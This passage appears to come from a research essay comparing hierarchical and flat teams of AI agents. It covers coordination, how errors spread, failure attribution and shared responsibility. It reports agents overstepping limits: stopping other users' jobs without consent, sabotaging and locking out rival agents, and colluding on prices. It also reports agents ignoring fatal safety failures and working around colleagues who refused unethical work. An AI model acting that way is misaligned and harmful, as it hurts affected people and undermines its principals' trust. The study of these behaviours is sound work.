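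Good coordination can also cut costs. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin (2026) of Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, compared an older and a newer multi-agent system as each rebuilt the database program SQLite from scratch. The better-coordinated system delivered similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A computer can check a proof like this only after somebody rewrites every step in a formal language such as Lean, and mathematicians expected the rewriting to take years. Agents have now done it twice, under different arrangements.

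Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first run, in which dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean over 11 days in August, using about six billion output tokens. In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that the researcher Tianyi Peng and his collaborators had designed for this kind of work. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement further or use the graph to find statements that were ready to work on. Each statement and each proof had its own file, so many agents could work at once without editing the same text. They could also search descriptions written in ordinary language to find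 results to reuse.

Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon. But according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond one line stating the goal. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. They also checked one another's estimates. When one agent had marked a lemma as a few days' work, another noticed that its proof relied on a result expected to take months.

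These agents seem to have worked largely as peers. The theorem itself was a hierarchy in Simon's sense, with statements nested inside other statements, and the agents used the graph for much of the coordination that an orchestrator would otherwise handle.

In the second run, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues reported in November, a lead agent worked with 999 helpers. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and finished in 28.7 hours. They did not use Prove2Me, and no researcher steered them. They used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as in the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long. Each agent had its own isolated computer, a copy of Lean, and access to a shared code repository and a database where agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work.

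The designers had removed most of the scaffolding, but they added a hierarchy. In the prompt, they told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The agents had to work out the rest of their organization themselves. The run therefore shows that a two-level hierarchy can succeed when agents have a lot of freedom within it, but it gives no evidence that they do better without one. Since the agents claimed tasks through the database, they may have relied on the lead less than the prompt suggests.

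The two runs also differed in ways that have nothing to do with organization:

- The second run used a newer model.
- It started with 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved, along with the necessary definitions.
- It had a list of 59 intermediate milestones and a sketch of the route, so much of the division of the problem was already done.
- It had many times more agents, which by itself would shorten the work.

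Any of the first three could explain much of the saving in tokens, and one successful run of each kind isn't enough to separate their effects.

Both runs also used Lean to check each proof, so no agent had to decide whether another's work was sound, and a careless lead could not have approved a false result. Few other jobs have such a reliable check, so a thousand agents writing a market report would depend much more on the lead's judgment.

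### Teams with no assigned roles

Agents can benefit from one another with even less structure. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents had no assigned roles, only a shared directory for their results. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. In another test, four communicating agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognizes handwritten digits. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461.

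However, independent agents could do better when computation was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. A shared breakthrough helps other agents only if they can tell that it is one, which fits the finding about recognizing correct reasoning. The experiment compares communication only with isolation, so a lead agent that passed on every breakthrough might have helped just as much.

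A team without assigned roles may not stay flat. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a run in which 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol played Minecraft for three hours with the goal of building a thriving civilization. A hierarchy formed from the order of names in the agent directory. Ada became the leader because it was listed first, which is a poor reason to put anyone in charge. It wrote the colony's plan, and others asked it for approval. The agents set up permits and a ration ledger and sent about 5,900 messages, but they spent the run in crowded shelters, short of food. One run can't show that the structure caused this, but the result fits Freeman's claim about informal structures.

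Roles can also emerge from a market. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time they develop specialized roles. The market supplies the prices that Hayek relied on and that ordinary flat teams lack. A person could see from a log of bids which agent won the right to act, but would still have to work out whether it deserved to.

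### What freedom adds to a hierarchy

Adding agents often helps little, whoever organizes them. *Do More Agents Help?* (Tao Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 and the same tools throughout. Five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower than the single agent and cost more. Only EvoAgent, which evolves its team instead of using a fixed one, roughly matched the single agent. This is some evidence for flexible organization, but not for using a team instead of a single agent.

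With recent models, the lead agent often decides how to organize the team. OpenAI and Anthropic now let a lead create subagents, give each one part of a task and assemble the results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared such teams with single agents on building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from the single agents' in only one of the four settings, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Having one agent think for longer was often a reasonable alternative.

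None of these experiments compares a self-organizing team with an orchestrator-worker team that has the same models and budget, so the value of self-organization over a fixed hierarchy is still unknown. In the closest comparisons, the learned strategies beat Mixture of Agents by nine points and by less than two points. Those results come from old models, and the gaps might have been smaller or larger against a hierarchy that could send work back.

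Developers don't have to choose between the two, however. In the second Fermat run, people fixed who was in charge and let the agents decide how to do the work. A developer could do the same and require the lead to write down each division of labor before the helpers begin. The agents would keep much of their flexibility, and people could still see who was responsible for what.

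## Does a hierarchy make errors easier to contain and trace?

Even if a hierarchy works no better than a flat team, a developer might prefer it if its mistakes do less damage or are easier to trace afterwards. A system can have one of these advantages without the other. An orchestrator that quietly corrects a worker's mistake contains it, even if nobody can later work out what went wrong. With a full record, people can trace a mistake even if it ruined the final report.

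### A checker that can also be wrong

Suppose ten workers each do one part of a job, and each makes a serious mistake 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten parts are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of runs contain at least one mistake. If an orchestrator reads every part and catches 70% of the mistakes, each part has a 1.5% chance of containing an uncaught mistake (30% of 5%), and the share of runs with at least one falls to 1 − 0.985^10, or about 14%.

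But the orchestrator also splits up the task and writes the final result, so it can introduce mistakes that no worker made. If it corrupts a share h of all runs, the share of bad runs is

1 − (1 − h) × 0.985^10

This gets back to 40% when h is about 30%, so an orchestrator that misunderstands the request in three runs out of ten cancels the whole benefit of its checking. If it catches only 35% of the workers' mistakes, perhaps because it runs on the same model and has the same weaknesses, the break-even value of h falls to about 17%.

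The first half of this calculation applies even if the checker isn't in charge. Two peers who each independently catch 45% of mistakes would together catch about 70%, provided that the worker acts on their reports. So we need to know how much more a central checker catches than peers do, and how far its own mistakes spread.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

The most quoted numbers on containment come from the controlled comparison by Kim and colleagues. They report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for the orchestrator-worker team, relative to a single agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that errors compound up to 17 times faster without information sharing.

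Kim and colleagues define the factor as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, which they estimated from the tokens in the traces. It can't refer to wrong answers, because the single agent failed on more than half of the problems and no team can fail 17 times as often as that. The paper is easy to misread on this point because it also describes individual mistakes cascading into the final output.

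The table sets the factor beside the failure rates, averaged over the six tasks, and the frequency of four kinds of error.

| | Single agent | Independent agents | Flat team | Orchestrator-worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification factor | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Problems failed | 54.5% | 62% | 53.9% | 56.0% |
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
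| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failures | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The fair comparison is between the hierarchy's 4.4 and the flat team's 7.8, because nobody checks anything in the independent arrangement. The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 therefore combines the benefit of checking with the benefit of having an orchestrator do it. Peer review alone, as in the flat team, achieves about three quarters of that drop.

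Even the gap between 7.8 and 4.4 is hard to interpret. Independent agents have by far the highest factor for work caused by coordination failures, even though they never coordinate and Kim and colleagues counted no such failures among them. The factor also had no significant effect of its own on success once the statistical model included the other coordination measures (p = 0.66).

The counts of specific errors are more useful. The orchestrator-worker team's rates of contradictions and omissions were two to three percentage points lower than the flat team's, and its rate of numerical errors was the same. This makes sense because an agent that reads every report can more easily notice that two of them disagree or that something is missing, while any agent can recheck a sum. But the advantage was small, and the hierarchy still failed slightly more often than the flat team.

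Letting workers talk to one another seems to reduce this containment somewhat. The hybrid team's coordination failure rate was 12.4%, and its numerical error rate was 26.4%, higher than the single agent's.

### Errors that spread like an infection

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, used the mathematics of epidemics to describe how one false statement spreads through a team. In their model, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the statement by round t, which means that it asserts the statement or relies on it. An agent that has adopted the statement drops it with probability δ in each round. An agent that reads it in another agent's output adopts it with probability β. Together these give

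s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads, so the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the error on.

While few agents have adopted the error, it grows if βρ > δ. ρ is the spectral radius of the matrix of who reads whom, which is roughly the number of agents that a circulating error can reach from each carrier per round. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone (a full mesh), each agent reaches four others, so ρ is 4. In a five-agent star, the hub reaches four workers but each worker reaches only the hub. The error can multiply by four over two rounds, so ρ is 2.

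Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting a meaningless code word in teams of five agents and counting how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran each topology 20 times.

| Topology | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Agents repeating it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a hub and four workers) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

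Both the star and the mesh are far above the threshold. An agent in the star was nearly twice as likely as one in the mesh to pick up the code word from each contact, but ρ is twice as large in the mesh, so these differences almost cancel out. The values of δ matter just as much, because agents almost never dropped the code word once they had it, so neither topology corrected itself.

A team below the growth condition's threshold is not necessarily safe. In the chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet the code word reached 92% of the agents, because an error can spread to every agent if each one passes it on without removing it. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic for early analysis.

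β can also differ between systems with the same topology. The researchers fitted the model to teams of four in existing software frameworks, this time with misleading instructions instead of a code word. The two stars had β values of 0.22 and 0.47, and the two meshes fell between them at 0.27 and 0.36. How a framework words and routes its messages may matter more than whether it has a hub.

A code word is also a poor stand-in for a belief, because agents have no reason to reject it. In a more realistic test, the first agent's instructions included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread. In one of the star-shaped teams, the hub passed the error to all the workers, so most of the team had adopted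 it by the second message.

### Where the mistake starts

The error counts from Kim and colleagues suggest that an orchestrator contains mistakes, while the infection experiments suggest that it spreads them. Both can be true, because the outcome depends on which agent makes the mistake. Xie and colleagues tested this in two star-shaped frameworks by planting the error in either the orchestrator or one worker.

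| Framework | Spread from the orchestrator | Spread from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A worker's error has to get past the orchestrator to reach any other agent, and it rarely did. An orchestrator's error goes straight to every worker as an instruction. The small model at the start of this section represents the first case with the 70% of mistakes that the orchestrator catches, and the second with h.

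If each of the four agents is equally likely to make the mistake, the average spread is about 32% in LangGraph and 37% in CrewAI (a quarter of the orchestrator's 100% plus three quarters of the figure for a worker). In the two meshes, the outdated notice reached every agent. So a hierarchy limits the spread of errors on average, but not in the worst case. The average may also overstate this advantage. If only the worker with the planted error used it, the spread would be 25%, so figures of 10% and 16% suggest that even that worker often didn't use it, perhaps because the orchestrator never called on it.

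Orchestrators seem to cause roughly their share of real failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts identify the cause of each. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures, often because they divided the task badly or picked the wrong agent for part of it. Agents that browsed the web, edited code or did other concrete work caused about half.

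A developer who chooses a hierarchy for containment should therefore check the orchestrator's plan before the workers start, and more carefully than any single worker's output. In another test by Xie and colleagues, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth came after 3.9 rounds. This is partly because more rounds pass before a later correction. But later work also builds on the contaminated rounds, so a late correction has to undo more than one false sentence.

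### Finding the cause of a failure

When containment fails, one way to work out what happened is to classify the failure. The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to the summary in *MASIF* (2026), they analyzed 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: unclear specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Typical examples are agents that misunderstand their roles, overwrite one another's context or get stuck in unproductive loops.

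*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes from MAST, a list of failure types, that poor coordination and design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. This is a reason to record how agents interact as well as what each one produced. But MAST doesn't identify which agent caused a particular failure.

Researchers call that second problem failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first benchmark for it, called Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. A model then had to name the agent responsible and the step where the error occurred.

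The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step where it went wrong was right 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Finding the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times in a run, so a model can identify the right agent even when it picks the wrong action. Knowing only the agent is often not enough to fix the system.

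People also found the work hard. The three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. To judge whether a web-browsing agent had made a mistake, they sometimes had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was there. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, and they disagreed about some of these until they talked them through. The experts specialized in AI agents and had no deadline, so a manager who has to approve a run within minutes would probably do much worse.

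### Does an orchestrator make the cause easier to find?

The logs in Who&When came from Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task. On the Magentic-One logs, the best method found the decisive step only 8.8% of the time.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) later reported more mixed results on the same benchmark. When a language model simply screened the logs, it identified the responsible agent more often in Magentic-One (53% to 42%) but the faulty step less often (19% to 29%). Fixed roles may make it easier to tell which agent failed. However, the Magentic-One runs had about three times as many model calls, so there were more steps to choose from, and the lower step accuracy may have nothing to do with the orchestrator.

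Chen and colleagues compared systems whose runs were closer in length, averaging 29 model calls for Magentic-One and 21 for Captain-Agent. They also included SWE-Agent, a single coding agent, and treated its planning and tool-use modules as the "agents" to which errors could be attributed. Their main method gave an AI agent the correct answer and let it search the complete trace.

| System | Responsible agent found | Decisive step found |
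|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (fixed team with an orchestrator) | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| Captain-Agent (team assembled for each task) | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 63.6% | 29.6% |

The results are almost identical. SWE-Agent worked on software bugs and the other two on questions about the world, so its row isn't strictly comparable. Still, the results show no sign that a fixed hierarchy or a single agent makes failures easier to trace. Captain-Agent also has an agent that plans and coordinates, so neither benchmark includes a truly flat team.

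The contents of the record made a much larger difference. Who&When logs hold only what each agent wrote, but Chen and colleagues also recorded what each agent had read, its instructions and its tools. Without this extra information, their method found the responsible agent 54% of the time instead of 66%, and the faulty step 17% of the time instead of 30%. If an analyst agent reports the wrong price, a developer can't tell from its output alone whether it misread the source or received a bad figure from another agent. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

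A 13-point gain from better records is far larger than the one-point spread between the systems, and a flat team can keep such records too.

One clear disadvantage of the hierarchy was that its early errors were harder to trace. Chen and colleagues divided the decisive errors in Magentic-One into thirds by when they happened. Their method found 52% of the latest errors, 19% of the middle ones and only 8% of the earliest. In the other two systems, its accuracy was about the same for all three groups. An early mistake in Magentic-One is often a bad plan, and the team can explore and replan for a long time before anything visibly breaks. By then the log contains many later errors that look more like the cause. The orchestrator's early errors can spread furthest, and they may also be the hardest to find.

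Newer tools do much better on short logs. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model that read the raw logs from the Captain-Agent part of Who&When found 46.4% of the decisive steps. An agent that instead explored a graph of which outputs had influenced which later ones found 55.2%, and it identified the responsible agent 71.2% of the time. Its answer was within three steps of the right one in 84% of cases, but this is a loose test because the runs averaged only about ten model calls, and a window of seven steps can cover most of a run.

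So automated attribution is improving quickly, partly through methods that organize the record after the run. This weakens the case for organizing the team itself to suit an auditor, because an analyst can draw an influence graph of the messages from either a flat team or a hierarchy.

### Whose mistake was it?

Different agents can be responsible for the same failure under the two benchmarks. Suppose the Researcher in the laptop team makes up a battery life figure and the Manager, whose job includes checking, approves it. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the Researcher's, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the report. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the Manager is responsible, because the report was still recoverable until the Manager failed to catch the error.

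Both answers are valid. A developer who wants to stop the Researcher from inventing things needs the first, and one who wants to know why the safeguard failed needs the second. But in a strict hierarchy where the orchestrator must check everything, the second answer makes it responsible for every mistake it misses, so a developer learns very little from seeing the orchestrator blamed. A record of both the original mistake and each missed chance to correct it would be more useful than a single name.

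*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the question of which agent caused an outcome from the question of who authorized the action. A hierarchy makes the second question easier to answer. If every task comes from the orchestrator and the log records its instructions, an auditor can look up who assigned the task and who accepted the result. In a flat team, an agent may have acted on another agent's suggestion that nobody formally approved. This advantage follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to establish it, but the written assignments must match what the workers did.

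The same framework gives three reasons why the search for a cause can fail. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognize in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from a combination of many reasonable actions. As an example of the third, the Researcher might keep only recent reviews, the Analyst only detailed ones and the Writer only the most common complaint, so that the report omits a rare but dangerous battery fault. No single agent is at fault here, however the agents are organized, but a hierarchy at least has an agent whose job is to look at the whole, so a developer knows which instructions to change.

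*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a full log may only make a wrong explanation look well supported if nobody can reliably identify the cause of a problem. It warns in particular against blaming the last visible error, which confuses where somebody noticed the problem with what caused it. In a hierarchy, the last visible error is often in a worker's output, even if the orchestrator's plan made it likely.

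### How much of the case for auditability has anyone measured?

Caldeira and Banerjee (2025), in *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, tested how the location of control affects transparency. They compared three versions of a multi-agent system that answers open-ended questions by retrieving and combining information. A single coordinator enforced the rules in the first version, each agent enforced them on its own work in the second, and a hybrid version combined overall supervision with local independence.

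The distributed version was the most transparent because its agents' reasoning was easier to follow, but it was slower because they ran additional checks and retries. The central and hybrid versions produced answers of similar quality much faster. People usually expect a hierarchy to be more transparent, not less. A plausible reason for the result is that agents that must check their own work also write down more of their reasoning, while a central coordinator can approve or reject a result without recording how the worker reached it.

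The result is a limited test of hierarchy because distributed governance is not the same as a flat team. A developer could build the same checks into the workers of an orchestrator-worker system. The comparison also covers only one kind of task, and a mistake can still go unnoticed in reasoning that is easy to follow. Still, the result is direct evidence that more central control doesn't automatically make a system more transparent, and that transparency can slow a system down even without a chain of command.

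Most claims that hierarchies are easier to audit lack comparable measurements. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, for example, argues from the design of such systems. Xiong and colleagues argue that agents which hide their internal work from one another will need richer audit trails before companies can rely on them. That is sensible advice, but it applies to hierarchies too, because an orchestrator's workers can also hide their work. The experiments that favor hierarchies mostly measure containment, so they can't show that an auditor would find the cause of a failure faster.

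The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Somebody could take the two laptop teams that Agachan and colleagues built and plant the same false specification in the Researcher's notes in both. They could then give people the two records and measure how often and how quickly these readers find the source of the error. They could also run a second version with the error in the Manager's instructions, where a hierarchy is likely to do worst.

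## Do agents behave more responsibly in a hierarchy?

An agent can notice a serious problem and do nothing because the problem is outside its task. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were slower to help in an emergency when they believed others were present. A hierarchy might prevent this, since every task has an owner and the orchestrator is responsible for the whole job, but it might also cause it, since each worker can treat everything outside its task as someone else's responsibility.

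### A manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on jobs where safety conflicts with a business goal. In one job, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost to $1,000 or less.

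No program can meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27, which brings the average cost to $1,445. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so even a program that never misjudged a patient would miss half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose how far to fall short of each.

The team was a hierarchy from the start, with a manager who split the work into eight parts and assigned each to a coder. The coders couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

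In a second job, the agents wrote a program that recommends 50 out of 90 news articles. Half of the articles were misinformation, which tended to be the most popular. The teams' programs recommended more misinformation than a single agent's, by 12 to 17 points with four of the models and 3 points with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the first job and the smallest on this one, so a developer can't predict a team's behavior from the strength of its model.

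Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the team in several ways. They gave the agents a group chat. Before splitting up the work, the manager had to write a safety document stating what the whole system must achieve. The manager also had to name one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could edit any file. The table shows the average gain over the unchanged team across all five models, in percentage points.

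| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis job, a safety lead alone brought the team level with a single agent. On the news job, the lead alone made almost no difference, and the lead and the document together closed only about two thirds of the gap. Recommending both is therefore much safer than recommending only the lead.

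The average for the group chat hides large differences between models. On the sepsis job, the chat raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and 16 with Opus 4.7, but lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6. Stronger models may be better at using a chat to raise safety problems. If so, newer models might need less formal structure, but two data points are weak evidence for this.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help on either job, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager. It did not help even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This is probably because a reviewer could only approve or request changes to the part it was reading, while the safety lead could change anything.

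### Where the responsibility went

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read every transcript from the sepsis job and check whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether any agent saw that the program was missing sepsis patients, and, if so, whether any agent tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the team was less likely than a single agent to do each of these. Some coders that saw the problem said another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said nothing.

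The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these three behaviors explain. On average, a single agent's catch rate was 24.1 points higher than the team's. Among runs that were alike in whether an agent had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it, the gap was only 3.9 points. The three behaviors account for (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1, or 84%, of the gap. They also account for 76% of the gain from the safety lead but only 6% of the gain from the safety document. The document seems instead to have made each coder more cautious about its own part.

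This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers randomized the team structures but not the behaviors, so something else could have caused both the testing and the better scores. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support every "yes" with a quotation.

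On the news job, the same three behaviors explained only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in the unchanged team noticed harm in 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis job. Diffusion of responsibility may still contribute to the gap on the news job, but most of that gap has some other cause.

### One duty or a chain of command?

Two other versions of the team suggest that the safety lead's success is not an argument for hierarchy. In one, coders had to take any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do, as in a normal chain of command. This didn't close the gap on the sepsis job. The manager could read the code but couldn't edit it, so it relied on coders to notice problems and fix them.

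In the other version, each of the eight coders was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and was told to fix any problem, wherever it came from. That didn't close the gap either. The coders had much the same duty and freedom to act as the safety lead, so the difference apparently came from giving the duty to one agent. The lead also needed the power to act on what it found, but it could use that power without giving anyone orders.

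A flat team could also appoint a safety lead. Nobody tried this on the software jobs, where every team had a manager, so it might not work as well. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote business proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with practices like predatory lending. The most effective change there was again a document combined with a lead, and this lead was outside the normal chain of delegation.

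Srinivasan and colleagues also used the proposal tasks to compare a flat team of eleven agents directly with a hierarchy of twelve. A model graded the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below a single agent and the hierarchy 0.95 below. Many of the single agent's proposals had no grade, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the four scenarios with complete data. The order then reversed, with the flat team 0.68 below the single agent and the hierarchy 0.51 below. With a different model as judge, the flat team did better again, by about half a point. Neither structure had a consistent advantage in these comparisons.

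An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of teams. It sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some flat, some hierarchical and some with random connections. The ethics gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on structure, and hierarchical teams scored slightly lower than the others on both ethics and business value.

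In their transcripts, some agents emailed ethical concerns to colleagues, who ignored the concerns and then left those agents out of later emails. When an agent refused to take part, the others worked around it, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to hear an objection. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale, and still 2.3 points higher when the researchers left out every refusal.

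This gap varies widely between models. Shen and colleagues found that it nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 on the consulting and sepsis tasks, and that there was no comparable gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. But later Claude models had large gaps on the sepsis task in the newer study, where the teams worked somewhat differently. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so it's unclear how well their remedies would work on other models.

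Delegation can weaken an agent's sense of responsibility. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that models which refuse harmful requests when working alone can fail to refuse them when one model directs the others, and attributes this partly to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent can rely on a superior or a subordinate to object, so a clear chain of command doesn't guarantee that any of them will.

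### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents discussed so far worked for a single client. People increasingly have their own agents, which may compete for the same computers, appointments or money. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible result, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

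| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A team lead |
| Queue for adding code | 92% | 81% | A known order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group made a special request. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

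The single agent isn't a hierarchy, because it has no subordinates. Its main advantage is that it can compare requests, because it sees all of them. But Paliskara and colleagues also added a lead to some of the teams, which comes closer to testing whether a hierarchy helps.

The lead helped most with the computing budget, where nobody had taken on the job of deciding whose work mattered most. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead improved the results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. With instructions to rank the work by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. The benefit therefore came at least partly from having an agent whose job was to set priorities.

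In the code queue, a team with a lead and a known order of priority reached 97% of the best result. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. In the clinic, better instructions alone raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The most important instruction was that agents must not send an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day appointment.

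Adding a lead didn't help with the group meals and trips. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5, 46% succeeded on a plain second attempt and 47% succeeded when only a lead could place the final order. The agents were failing because they placed orders before reading their messages. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but had read it in time in only about half to two thirds of cases. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, the success rate rose to 73%.

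A high group score doesn't always mean that the agents behaved well. In the computing task, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the agents often removed lower-value work.

### When peers have conflicting orders

Agents can behave much worse when their instructions conflict. In an experiment by Anthropic, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

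Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An orchestrator that had seen all three instructions would probably have noticed the contradiction before the work started, which is an advantage of having one agent with an overview. But the orchestrator couldn't have known which language the users would prefer.

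Peers can also cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents set prices for the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. A manager told to maximize the group's profit would have no reason to stop this.

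Another of Anthropic's experiments helps explain why a single agent's concern may not change a group's decision. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and those facts combined favored the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A safety problem that only one worker has noticed is likewise a fact the rest of the group doesn't know. A lead might help by asking each worker what it knows, but Anthropic didn't test that.

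### Does the hierarchy have to be visible?

The leads in these experiments did their work openly, but some systems hide the orchestrator even from its workers. Fukui's 365-run study, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden coordinator, or no leader.

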